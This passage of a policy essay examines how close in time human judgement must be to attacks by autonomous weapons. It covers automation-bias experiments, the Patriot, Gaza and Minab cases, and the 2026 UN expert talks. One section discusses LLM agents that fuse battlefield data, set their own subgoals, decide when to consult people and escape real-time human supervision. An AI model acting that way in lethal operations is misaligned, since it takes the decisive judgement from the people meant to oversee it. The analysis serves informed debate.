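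Neither condition specifies when a person must decide. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda argues that commanders who properly follow procedures such as NATO's keep sufficient control even if nobody takes part in the strike itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in space or time, but they argue that existing procedures are not enough, because a rule that commanders must understand a weapon does not ensure that they do. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider, including whether enemies could tamper with the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off at once.

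Their theory allows the human decision to be made early, but its tracking condition requires the weapon to be able to respond when the reasons for that decision change. Suppose the two sides announce a ceasefire at 14:00, while the radar-hunting munition is still searching. The commander's reasons have now changed, but a munition with no communications link goes on acting on the reasons of 10:00. It fails the tracking condition even though it follows its original instructions perfectly. It also fails to track facts such as a family living beside the radar.

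A weapon's user could partly make up for its limits by choosing where to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if planners give it a separate lane. In the same way, a munition that cannot detect people may still be under control if its user chooses an empty desert. They conclude that highly autonomous weapons could in future remain under meaningful human control if people confine them to the right kinds of operation. But a weapon that decides to attack without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under such control, given the abilities of robots in 2018.

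The theory was not meant to settle whether an attack is lawful. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants for the commander's reasons and the commander is plainly to blame.

### Cases that nobody listed

A commander who judges in advance has to anticipate what could happen, which is notoriously hard in war. *Meaningful human command* itself quotes the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. It adds that a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British at Goose Green in the Falklands War. Commanders in the field can depart from a plan, but a weapon acting alone can do so only in ways that somebody set beforehand.

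Defenders of advance judgement need not list every case, however, because they can list the cases in which the weapon may fire and have it hold fire in all others. The seabed weapon could attack only a vessel that sounds like a landing ship, is inside the closed area and is heading for the coast. It would hold fire on a hospital ship nobody expected, because the ship would not meet these conditions. The weapon would also let some enemy ships through, which a navy facing an invasion may be reluctant to accept.

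This solution works only if the weapon can detect that a case is not on the list. *Meaningful human command* gives the example of a sensor that reports with 95 per cent confidence that it sees an enemy truck. In clear weather and familiar surroundings, that figure may be reliable. In fog, the software might classify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy might set out cardboard shapes to fool it. A rule to hold fire in doubtful cases does not help if the weapon reports high confidence even when it is wrong. A list also goes out of date if the weapon changes its own target profile after launch.

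Some cases remain difficult even if the commander foresees them and the weapon recognises them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that often our reasons make neither of two options better, yet the options are not equally good either. His examples include the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. He examines three ways of deciding which reasons a system should track, and finds that none solves the problem. The proportionality rule can produce cases like this. If a weapon detects four civilians next to an important radar, the commander's reasons may not settle whether to strike, however accurately the weapon tracks those reasons.

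A person on the spot may have no better answer, but can make a choice and defend it. A commander can also do this in advance, for instance by setting the weapon never to strike if it detects anyone nearby. But this helps only if the weapon can detect people. Otherwise the commander has to keep it away from places where people might be, or have someone else watching who can stop it.

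## Judgement close to the attack but made in seconds

Someone who is watching a weapon and can stop it is able to judge an attack just before it happens, as the proximity claim requires. But that person may have only a few seconds and may see only what the software displays. An operator who approves a strike without checking anything has acted at the right time but without exercising judgement.

Operators may do this because they trust the machine that proposed the strike. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated systems more than their reliability warrants. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of their own worse judgement.

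### Experiments on trusting the machine

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they played ten more, with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly visible aircraft. In most rounds, they received advice after answering and could then change their answer. The advice came from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

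Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

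It was often sensible for participants to change their answers, though, because much of the advice was right and came from an extensively tested adviser. The average participant had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing. The experiment also provides little evidence about haste. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but difficulty combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft they could see.

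Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they saw, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the amount of testing made almost no difference to the civilians.

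These results suggest that future officers are less gullible than civilians of the same age, but they don't explain why. The estimates adjust for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. The cadets also had no fear of being killed, and their mistakes could not kill anyone.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of those rounds, or roughly 1,580, included an AI adviser. The analysis covers almost the same number, 1,592. If it does include rounds in which the AI agreed,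 someone who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected it.

In both experiments, participants answered before they saw any advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a civilian study of time-critical medical decisions, used a similar order, showing the AI's recommendation only after a spoken description of the case. Participants made 102 decisions in cases where the recommendation was wrong. They finished 31 of these decisions before the recommendation appeared, and they switched to a wrong answer, or first chose one, after seeing it in only eight. An operator using software that proposes targets sees the machine's answer before forming their own, so the experiments probably understate how often such an operator would go along with a mistake.

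More reliable software may make operators check less, because a long run of good proposals gives them little reason to examine the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that should distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also describe human failures and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

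A crew that believes a missile is coming may die if it waits, and a few seconds is hardly enough time to work out whether its equipment is wrong. The crew's superiors had weeks to decide when the batteries should run on automated settings and how crews would learn where friendly aircraft were flying. For weapons this fast, judgements made in advance are likely to be better than those made in the seconds before firing.

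Telling crews to distrust the machine would not solve the problem either. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

### The reports from Gaza

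News reports in 2024 alleged that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving strikes in Gaza. Israel's military disputed this. The reports concerned Lavender, a decision-support system that searches databases for suspected combatants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

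If so, an earlier decision mattered more than the operators' speed. If commanders allow strikes on anyone whom the software rates as at least 90 per cent likely to be a fighter, and the ratings are accurate, up to 100 of every 1,000 people on the list are not fighters. The ratings cannot show which ones. An officer with an hour for each name and an independent source of information might find some of them. An officer with 20 seconds would find very few, and so would one who had an hour but could see only the rating. The commanders who accepted the 90 per cent threshold would have made the most important judgement, perhaps months before the strike.

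### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In mid-October the Pentagon said its investigation was still ongoing and had published no findings, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

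Most of what the public knows about the role of AI comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Many newspapers have repeated their account, but that does not confirm it. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. For years, satellite images had shown a playground, separate entrances and walls between the school and the base. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

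American planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps staff to produce and rank targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

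Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the company has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

None of this shows that AI chose the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people keep final authority over what to strike and when. The officials describe a subtler failure, in which staff treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. Researchers call this an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues tested only errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, so the cadets' good results don't show whether they would have avoided the failure the officials describe.

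A United Nations fact-finding mission reported on 17 September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. It concluded that those responsible knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Bloomberg's account gives a different reason for the strike, though both could be true if the old classification made the intelligence about the commander easier to believe.

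Making the decision closer to the time of the strike would not by itself have saved the children, because the school had been there for years. Anyone who compared the target list with a recent satellite image a month before the strike would have had a good chance of noticing the school, while an officer relying on the database a minute before launch would have missed it.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds. Each review could have taken longer than that, because many people can work at once and can prepare target lists before a war. But software reduces the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven, with only 20 people, performed comparably to a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. With so few people, it is less likely that one of them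 will know about the school.

That September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

### When software makes the picture

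Training might reduce automation bias, because the fault lies with the person at the screen. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic describes a problem that would remain even if the operator were alert and sceptical. She examines agents built on large language models. These agents use tools such as databases and sensors, plan steps towards a goal, carry them out, check the results and try again if necessary. Her main concern is data fusion, the combining of many sources of information into one picture of the battlefield.

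Older fusion software follows rules that somebody set in advance, such as raising an alert when a vehicle crosses a line. With an agent, a commander could ask in plain language which of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent might find that three cameras had recorded a small patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and reply with a probable answer.

Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful:

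- *Initiative*: the agent can send another drone to look, and can determine when to consult a person.
- *Interpretation*: it reconciles conflicting reports, for instance when a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol describes "a small convoy".
- *Goal-directedness*: it breaks a commander's instruction into smaller goals and reorders them as circumstances change.
- *Dynamic memory*: it uses past events to interpret new ones. If tree shade once changed the apparent colour of a vehicle, it might proceed with lower confidence the next time.

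She argues that each of these takes decisions away from people. Her argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Human judgement does what people want it to do only if it is part of the explanation and justification of why a force struck this target.
2. Much of that explanation lies in how somebody, or something, selected and interpreted the data.
3. When agents built on language models do this work, people do not.
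4. Therefore, when such agents do this work, human judgement does not play the part it should, even if a person approves the strike.

Davidovic accepts that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. Her model of the task is Anduril's Lattice, a command system that already fuses sensor data, but she finds no public evidence that it relies on a language-model agent. However, she quotes the Pentagon's promise, in its AI strategy of January 2026, to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is another name for the steps in the "loop".

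She considers three objections. One is that people exercise enough judgement when they develop and test the agent. She replies that at some point human judgement becomes too remote from the outcome to explain it. An agent that sets its own subgoals and remembers past missions may treat two situations differently even though they look the same to an observer and neither the developer nor the commander intended the difference. By contrast, the user of a munition with a fixed target profile can at least know in advance what will trigger it.

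Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic thinks nobody could follow so much processing in real time without another AI system, which would also have to interpret what it monitored. The supervisor would then be judging whether the agents were working as expected, not whether the evidence about a target was good.

The objection closest to the proximity claim is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man. A police officer told the prosecutor that someone resembling the man was near the scene and that the man owns the same type of gun as the killer, but left out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor signed the charging papers, but made the mistake because of the omission. Similarly, an operator can carefully study the information the agent presents and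 still know nothing about what it discarded.

The comparison shows why more time does not always help, but commanders have always depended on information that other people put together. A general in 2003 saw only what a large staff had selected, so on Davidovic's second premise the general's judgement explained little either. She could reply that the staff had exercised human judgement, whereas nobody does when an agent makes the selection. That difference matters to anyone who believes that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. Someone who cares mainly about civilian deaths would ask whether the agent makes fewer serious omissions than the staff. In the Minab case, by Bloomberg's account, people failed to pass on the analyst's note, and an agent with access to both systems might have found it.

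How much an agent displaces human judgement also depends on its design. If it shows the operator the three camera images with the patch of blue, the operator can ask whether the blue is a jacket or a tarpaulin. If it reports only that the second truck is 80 per cent likely to hold the hostage, the operator has nothing to examine. The images would not reveal that the agent had ignored a fourth camera, so the operator would also need a way to search the original data and time to do it.

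Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, but she rejects a ban as unrealistic because the technology is already spreading. The ban on anti-personnel mines weakens that argument, since mines were already widespread when it was adopted. Instead of a ban, she proposes that governments stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard in parts of the kill chain where it can have no real effect. She wants them to develop new ways of testing agents, including together with the people who use them, and to require safeguards that do not rely on a language model to interpret them. She also wants limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. These limits would depend on whether the judgement is meant to serve safety, responsibility or dignity. The distance depends on how many interpretations come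 between the person and the facts, so it can be large even when the person decides a second before the strike.

### How long a person needs

The proximity claim is usually a warning against judging too early, but an operator can also judge too quickly. Suppose that the picture on the screen contains a serious mistake in 10 per cent of cases, such as a school bus labelled as a troop carrier, and that an operator who looks for mistakes takes five minutes on average to find one. The chance that a mistake is present and still undetected after *t* minutes is then 10 per cent × exp(−*t*/5). The picture also goes out of date while the operator checks it, because civilians may arrive, and we assume they do so at the invented rates used earlier for the desert, the farmland and the edge of a town.

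The table shows the chance that the picture is wrong for either reason, assuming the weapon strikes as soon as the review ends and the operator receives no new information during the review.

| Length of review | Desert | Farmland | Edge of a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 9.4% | 9.4% | 12% |
| 12 minutes | 0.9% | 2.9% | 70% |
| One hour | 0.1% | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
| Six hours | 0.6% | 45% | Nearly 100% |

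On the farmland, approving a strike after 20 seconds is about as risky as taking an hour, and the risk is lowest at about 12 minutes. In the desert, deciding too quickly is much more dangerous than taking too long. At the edge of the town, people arrive faster than the operator can check, so no length of review is good enough. The operator there should not strike without a live picture throughout the review.

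These figures apply only if the operator can find mistakes. If the screen shows only the software's conclusion, the chance of a mistake stays at 10 per cent however long the operator looks. Extra time helps only someone who can consult the original images or another source.

The operator must also be free to refuse. A formal right of refusal may mean little if superiors expect a certain number of strikes a day, or if refusing means explaining to an impatient commander why the machine is wrong. Social pressure can also push people to reject good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), a civilian experiment on classifying images, found that people who worried about how they appeared to others followed an AI's recommendations less often. They knew the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, but when they overrode it, their own answers were right only about 25 per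 cent of the time.

The share of proposals that operators approve does not show whether they are judging each one. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. An operator who approves 950 may have caught all 50 mistakes, or may have refused 50 proposals at random and caught two or three. Armed forces could tell the difference in training by inserting proposals they know to be wrong, much as the researchers gave wrong advice to the cadets. If operators approve most of these, they need more time or better information before they approve real strikes.

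## What governments have agreed, and how their rules treat time

Governments have not agreed how early is too early for a person to judge an attack. In 2025 the chair of the GGE, Robert in den Bosch, asked them whether people can exercise judgement before a weapon selects its target, and what should determine "the necessary amount and timing" of human judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

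On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries supported it. The report sets out elements of a possible agreement, but it is not a treaty and creates no obligations. In November the parties to the CCW gave the group two more years to turn the elements into an instrument, and left open whether the instrument would be binding.

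### The December 2025 draft

The experts worked for two and a half years on a draft that the chair kept revising. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December, from just before the final year of bargaining (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). It prohibited the use of any such weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and listed five measures through which states should ensure it:

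- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Users limit the scale of the operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it.
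- Users keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

None of these requires a person to judge an attack shortly before it happens. The munition that a commander releases at 10:00 to hunt radars for six hours could meet all five. Somebody assesses the attack's legality before launch, the search has an area and an end, the library of radar signatures is fixed, and the munition can strike only once. If it also destroys itself at 16:00, it meets the fourth measure even if nobody can contact it, because that measure uses "and/or" rather than "and".

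Time still matters in the draft, which lists duration among the things to limit but gives no number of hours. It matters more in the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, because forecasts get worse with time, and they do so faster in a town than in a desert. This amounts to the weak form of the proximity claim.

### What changed in 2026

The UN disarmament office's page for the talks (UNODA, 2026) lists four full drafts between December 2025 and 3 September 2026, plus two sets of partial changes that the chair suggested. The states debated his suggestions on judgement and control on 1 September, three days before they adopted the report. The main source for that debate is an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

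| Measure | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Chair's suggestions, debated on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the duration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit the area | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit the number of engagements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defined perimeter, military objects only | Yes | No | No |
| Timely deactivation or neutralisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No significant change of parameters without a person | Yes | Yes, while the weapon is active in an operation | Yes, at any time |

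In den Bosch circulated one more full draft on 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he described the changes to the list of measures as mainly stylistic, though he split the measure on the chain of command in two. He also removed a paragraph that told states not to manufacture or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" there because it is treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

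The adopted report therefore very probably kept the limits on duration and area but dropped the limit on the number of engagements. The drafts are less reliable for the exact wording, because delegations kept bargaining until the last evening. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, at which in den Bosch presented the result. He described a requirement of control and human judgement, an explanation of how people exercise them, and relevant measures. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

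The limit on engagements had drawn the most argument. Czechia pointed out that a system facing several incoming threats may have to fire many times in quick succession. Türkiye thought nobody could sensibly fix a number in advance for several platforms working together. Italy feared that a cap would lead to a proliferation of systems, presumably because armies would buy more weapons if each could fire only a limited number of times. Germany and South Korea thought a limit on the scale of the operation already served the same purpose. But Egypt valued the cap as one of the few safeguards that anyone could count and verify, and Ireland called it one of the few concrete constraints on time in the text.

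Ireland's reason is the weaker of the two. A munition that can strike only once would satisfy any cap on strikes and could still search for a month, while a Phalanx gun may fire at several missiles within a minute of the captain's decision. A cap does limit the damage when a judgement turns out to be wrong. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a target profile also matches the local ambulances, and that if it does, every strike hits one. A weapon with one shot will then hit 0.1 ambulances on average, and a weapon with twenty shots will hit two.

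The measure on perimeters and military objects was already gone from the July draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as warships, tanks and military radars. This would probably do more to keep judgements from going out of date than a limit set in hours, because the status of such objects seldom changes. The ICRC also repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but still considered the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

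By September the draft's central phrase had also changed, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The chair explained that some delegations found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. Portugal objected that the new order could suggest control without any human involvement. Egypt feared that a weapon might be judged acceptable because of its technical controls, with human judgement "reduced to an afterthought". This worry is fair where an operator presses a key by reflex, although the chair stated in the next sentence that human beings exercise the control. Germany also preferred the old order, but thought the content of the paragraphs mattered more.

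### One judgement before launch

Under that next sentence, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined "on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the use would comply with IHL. Because this determination is a forecast, a commander could meet the requirement by making it at 10:00 or the evening before.

Ireland objected that the longer a weapon operates by itself, the wider the gap grows between a person's judgement and the use of force, and that a determination made once, before activation, "becomes progressively less meaningful". According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland proposed instead that people must keep the judgement needed to determine that the effects will be lawful, and the ability to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Ireland said that this did not require constant direct control and that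 existing practice already met the standard.

The radar-hunting munition would not meet Ireland's proposal, because nobody can intervene after 10:00. If the Harpy is "fire and forget", as its maker advertises, Ireland was too generous about existing practice. But the proposal avoids the familiar objection that nobody can recall a shell or a cruise missile either, because the draft's definition excludes weapons when their crews choose a specific target.

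Germany liked the proposal but wanted to drop its last six words, "throughout the operation of the system", because they could be read as requiring constant oversight, which in its view IHL does not require. In the munition example, the commander could give effect to the judgement by setting a six-hour limit and a search area if those words were dropped, but if they stayed, somebody would have to be able to stop the munition at 13:00 if refugees appeared.

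Czechia defended early judgement more openly. It said that people exercise judgement when they review and test a weapon and when they set its target profile, area and time limits, so judgement need not come only "immediately prior to each individual engagement". It did not accept handing the legal assessment to another autonomous system. Switzerland accepted control through measures that people take before launch, but insisted that an assessment alone was not enough and that the measures must actually limit the weapon's effects.

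Austria rejected any wording that suggested a one-off authorisation was enough, and wanted the paragraph to mention changing circumstances and reassessment. This went further than Ireland's proposal, because being able to stop a weapon does not oblige anyone to look again at what it is doing. Neither country asked for a person to approve each strike. The strictest wording in the debate therefore required people to stay able to act on their judgement, and perhaps to renew it, but did not say when they had to make it. A clause requiring judgement close to the attack could hardly have won consensus three days later, because some states thought even Ireland's six words went too far.

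### Which weapons the definition covers

All of this applies only to weapons that meet the definition in paragraph 25. The December draft covered a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. By the final session, the paragraph also excluded any system when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets.

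Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded how the group understood the definition. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what it was designed for. A "specific group of targets" is one that personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a class of target and the system determines which objects in that class to engage, the system is still an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 directive makes much the same distinction between a tank formation and a model of tank.

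Norway had applied the idea to examples a few days earlier. It thought a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road would count as a group, because the tanks are together in space and time. Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not, so on Norway's reading a weapon that searched for and attacked all three would be autonomous, even if planners had picked out each of them.

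Time nearly became part of the definition. The chair, following an idea from Brazil, suggested that a weapon should fall outside the definition only if people had also determined "the moment of engagement". Brazil wanted to prevent states from excluding a weapon merely because its users had named a target, when they did not know the circumstances in which it would strike. Suppose a crew sees a tank column at dawn and sends a munition to find it, and the munition reaches the column at dusk in the middle of a village. Without the added condition, the clauses on control would not apply because the crew had determined the target, though the ordinary rules on attack still would.

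Few delegations liked the word "moment". The United Kingdom argued, and Norway agreed, that people often cannot fix the precise moment of an attack in advance. The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States suggested "timing of attack". Singapore replied that people can only anticipate the circumstances of a future attack, not determine them, because the weather and the enemy can change. China said that weapons triggered by their targets have existed since the First World War and that their users can never determine the moment of attack, so the addition would cover many weapons that are not autonomous.

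Israel wanted to delete the phrase about the moment, though it was still considering the British and American alternatives. It said that people have already made the critical judgement once they have determined the specific target. This view is reasonable for a bridge but poor for a moving column, because the people around a column change as it moves. On 4 September, in den Bosch recorded the group's understanding. He explained who has to determine the group of targets but did not mention the moment or the circumstances of the engagement.

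### Whether control is law, and who chooses its form

The dispute about timing depends partly on whether human control and judgement are legal requirements in themselves. If they are only ways of following existing rules, a state that makes its judgements early and still obeys those rules has broken no law.

The United States takes this view. On 1 September it called control and human judgement components of compliance with IHL that "are not and should not be legal rules or standards". It agreed that people must make judgements in good faith on the information they have and put them into effect, including through measures taken before anyone uses the weapon. But it opposed the chair's condition that people determine that the use will be lawful, arguing that existing law requires no specific determination and that making one is not always practical. This objection is persuasive if a "determination"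 is a formal finding for every strike. It is weaker if the word has its ordinary meaning, because attackers must refrain from disproportionate attacks and so have to reach some conclusion about whether theirs is disproportionate.

Türkiye made the legal argument in more detail, saying that state practice on autonomous weapons is still forming, so customary law does not yet contain a separate requirement of human control. It also argued that during jamming or cyber attacks, a weapon may need to defend itself, navigate and finish its mission without contacting anyone. It therefore asked for an assurance that control need not be constant or direct, and resisted a rule requiring a person to approve every change of parameters in advance.

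Before the adoption, Türkiye stated its interpretation of the report, according to the United Nations transcript. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. It also understood the clauses containing "must" to bind each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, which matters because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. It read the clause on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, including to protect itself, within limits that a person authorised beforehand. The statement does not change the report, but it shows that at least one government accepted the text on the basis that earlier authorisation can be enough.

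Russia agrees that people should control these weapons and wants each state to choose how. It asked the group to delete the reference to anticipated effects, because a forecast can turn out to be wrong and somebody would have to rule on whether the user had forecast properly. But the proportionality rule has always depended on the harm an attacker expects, so states already face that difficulty. Russia also wanted the text to provide that duration and area "can be limited", which would leave a state free to set no limit. At the preparatory meeting it said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

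Several other governments treated the measures as examples, which gave states a good deal of freedom. South Korea, Czechia, India and France said that a state need not apply all of them in every case. India added that people cannot always deactivate a weapon in time, because this depends on its design. Ireland, however, regarded the measures as "what makes compliance possible" and wanted them to be mandatory. If the measures are only examples, a state could keep a responsible chain of command, fit a self-destruct mechanism and still let a weapon search for a month, as long as the state could anticipate the effects.

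Stop Killer Robots argued in the same debate that the level of judgement and control should always be the same, "which is to say sufficient", while the measures that achieve it may vary. By that standard, a six-hour search might be acceptable in the desert and a six-minute one unacceptable in a town. The coalition accepted that control need not be constant, but it regretted the loss of the perimeter and of the limit on engagements. Without limits of this kind, "sufficient" could be interpreted as loosely as "appropriate".

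The United Kingdom focused on whether the text was legally and operationally sound. In its first reaction to the draft of 3 September, it found the text clearer and more concise than before, and expected it to start further discussion among lawyers and engineers. Austria described the same draft as a minimum basis for moving forward.

### American policy in 2026

The United States can refuse to accept human judgement as a legal standard in Geneva and still require it at home, because Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days, a period that ended no later than September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, or whether the new version will keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as the 2023 revision did.

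The targeting manual that the US military approved in April describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, which suggests where US policy may be heading. A person monitoring a strike as it happens is closer to it in time than the commander who releases a munition at 10:00, but may have decided nothing about the attack. If the revised directive required only monitoring, US policy could satisfy a demand for human involvement close to the attack while requiring less judgement than it does now.

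### The November decision

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty under the convention (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

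The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and the conference did not commit to one. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on "develop" instead. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

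Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted states to agree a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC noted that in October 163 states had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument.

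A majority of that size cannot decide the matter in Geneva, because the CCW works by consensus and a single state can block a decision. The General Assembly decides by vote, so supporters of a treaty could take the subject there, as states did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after a conference that required consensus had failed. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A treaty would not bind the main military powers if they did not join, but it might influence what their allies were willing to buy and use.

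Within the CCW, the experts can use the two years to settle the question that In den Bosch asked in 2025. A rule that people must remain able to stop a weapon until it strikes would need the agreement of Türkiye, Russia and the United States, all of which wanted looser wording than Ireland's at the September session.
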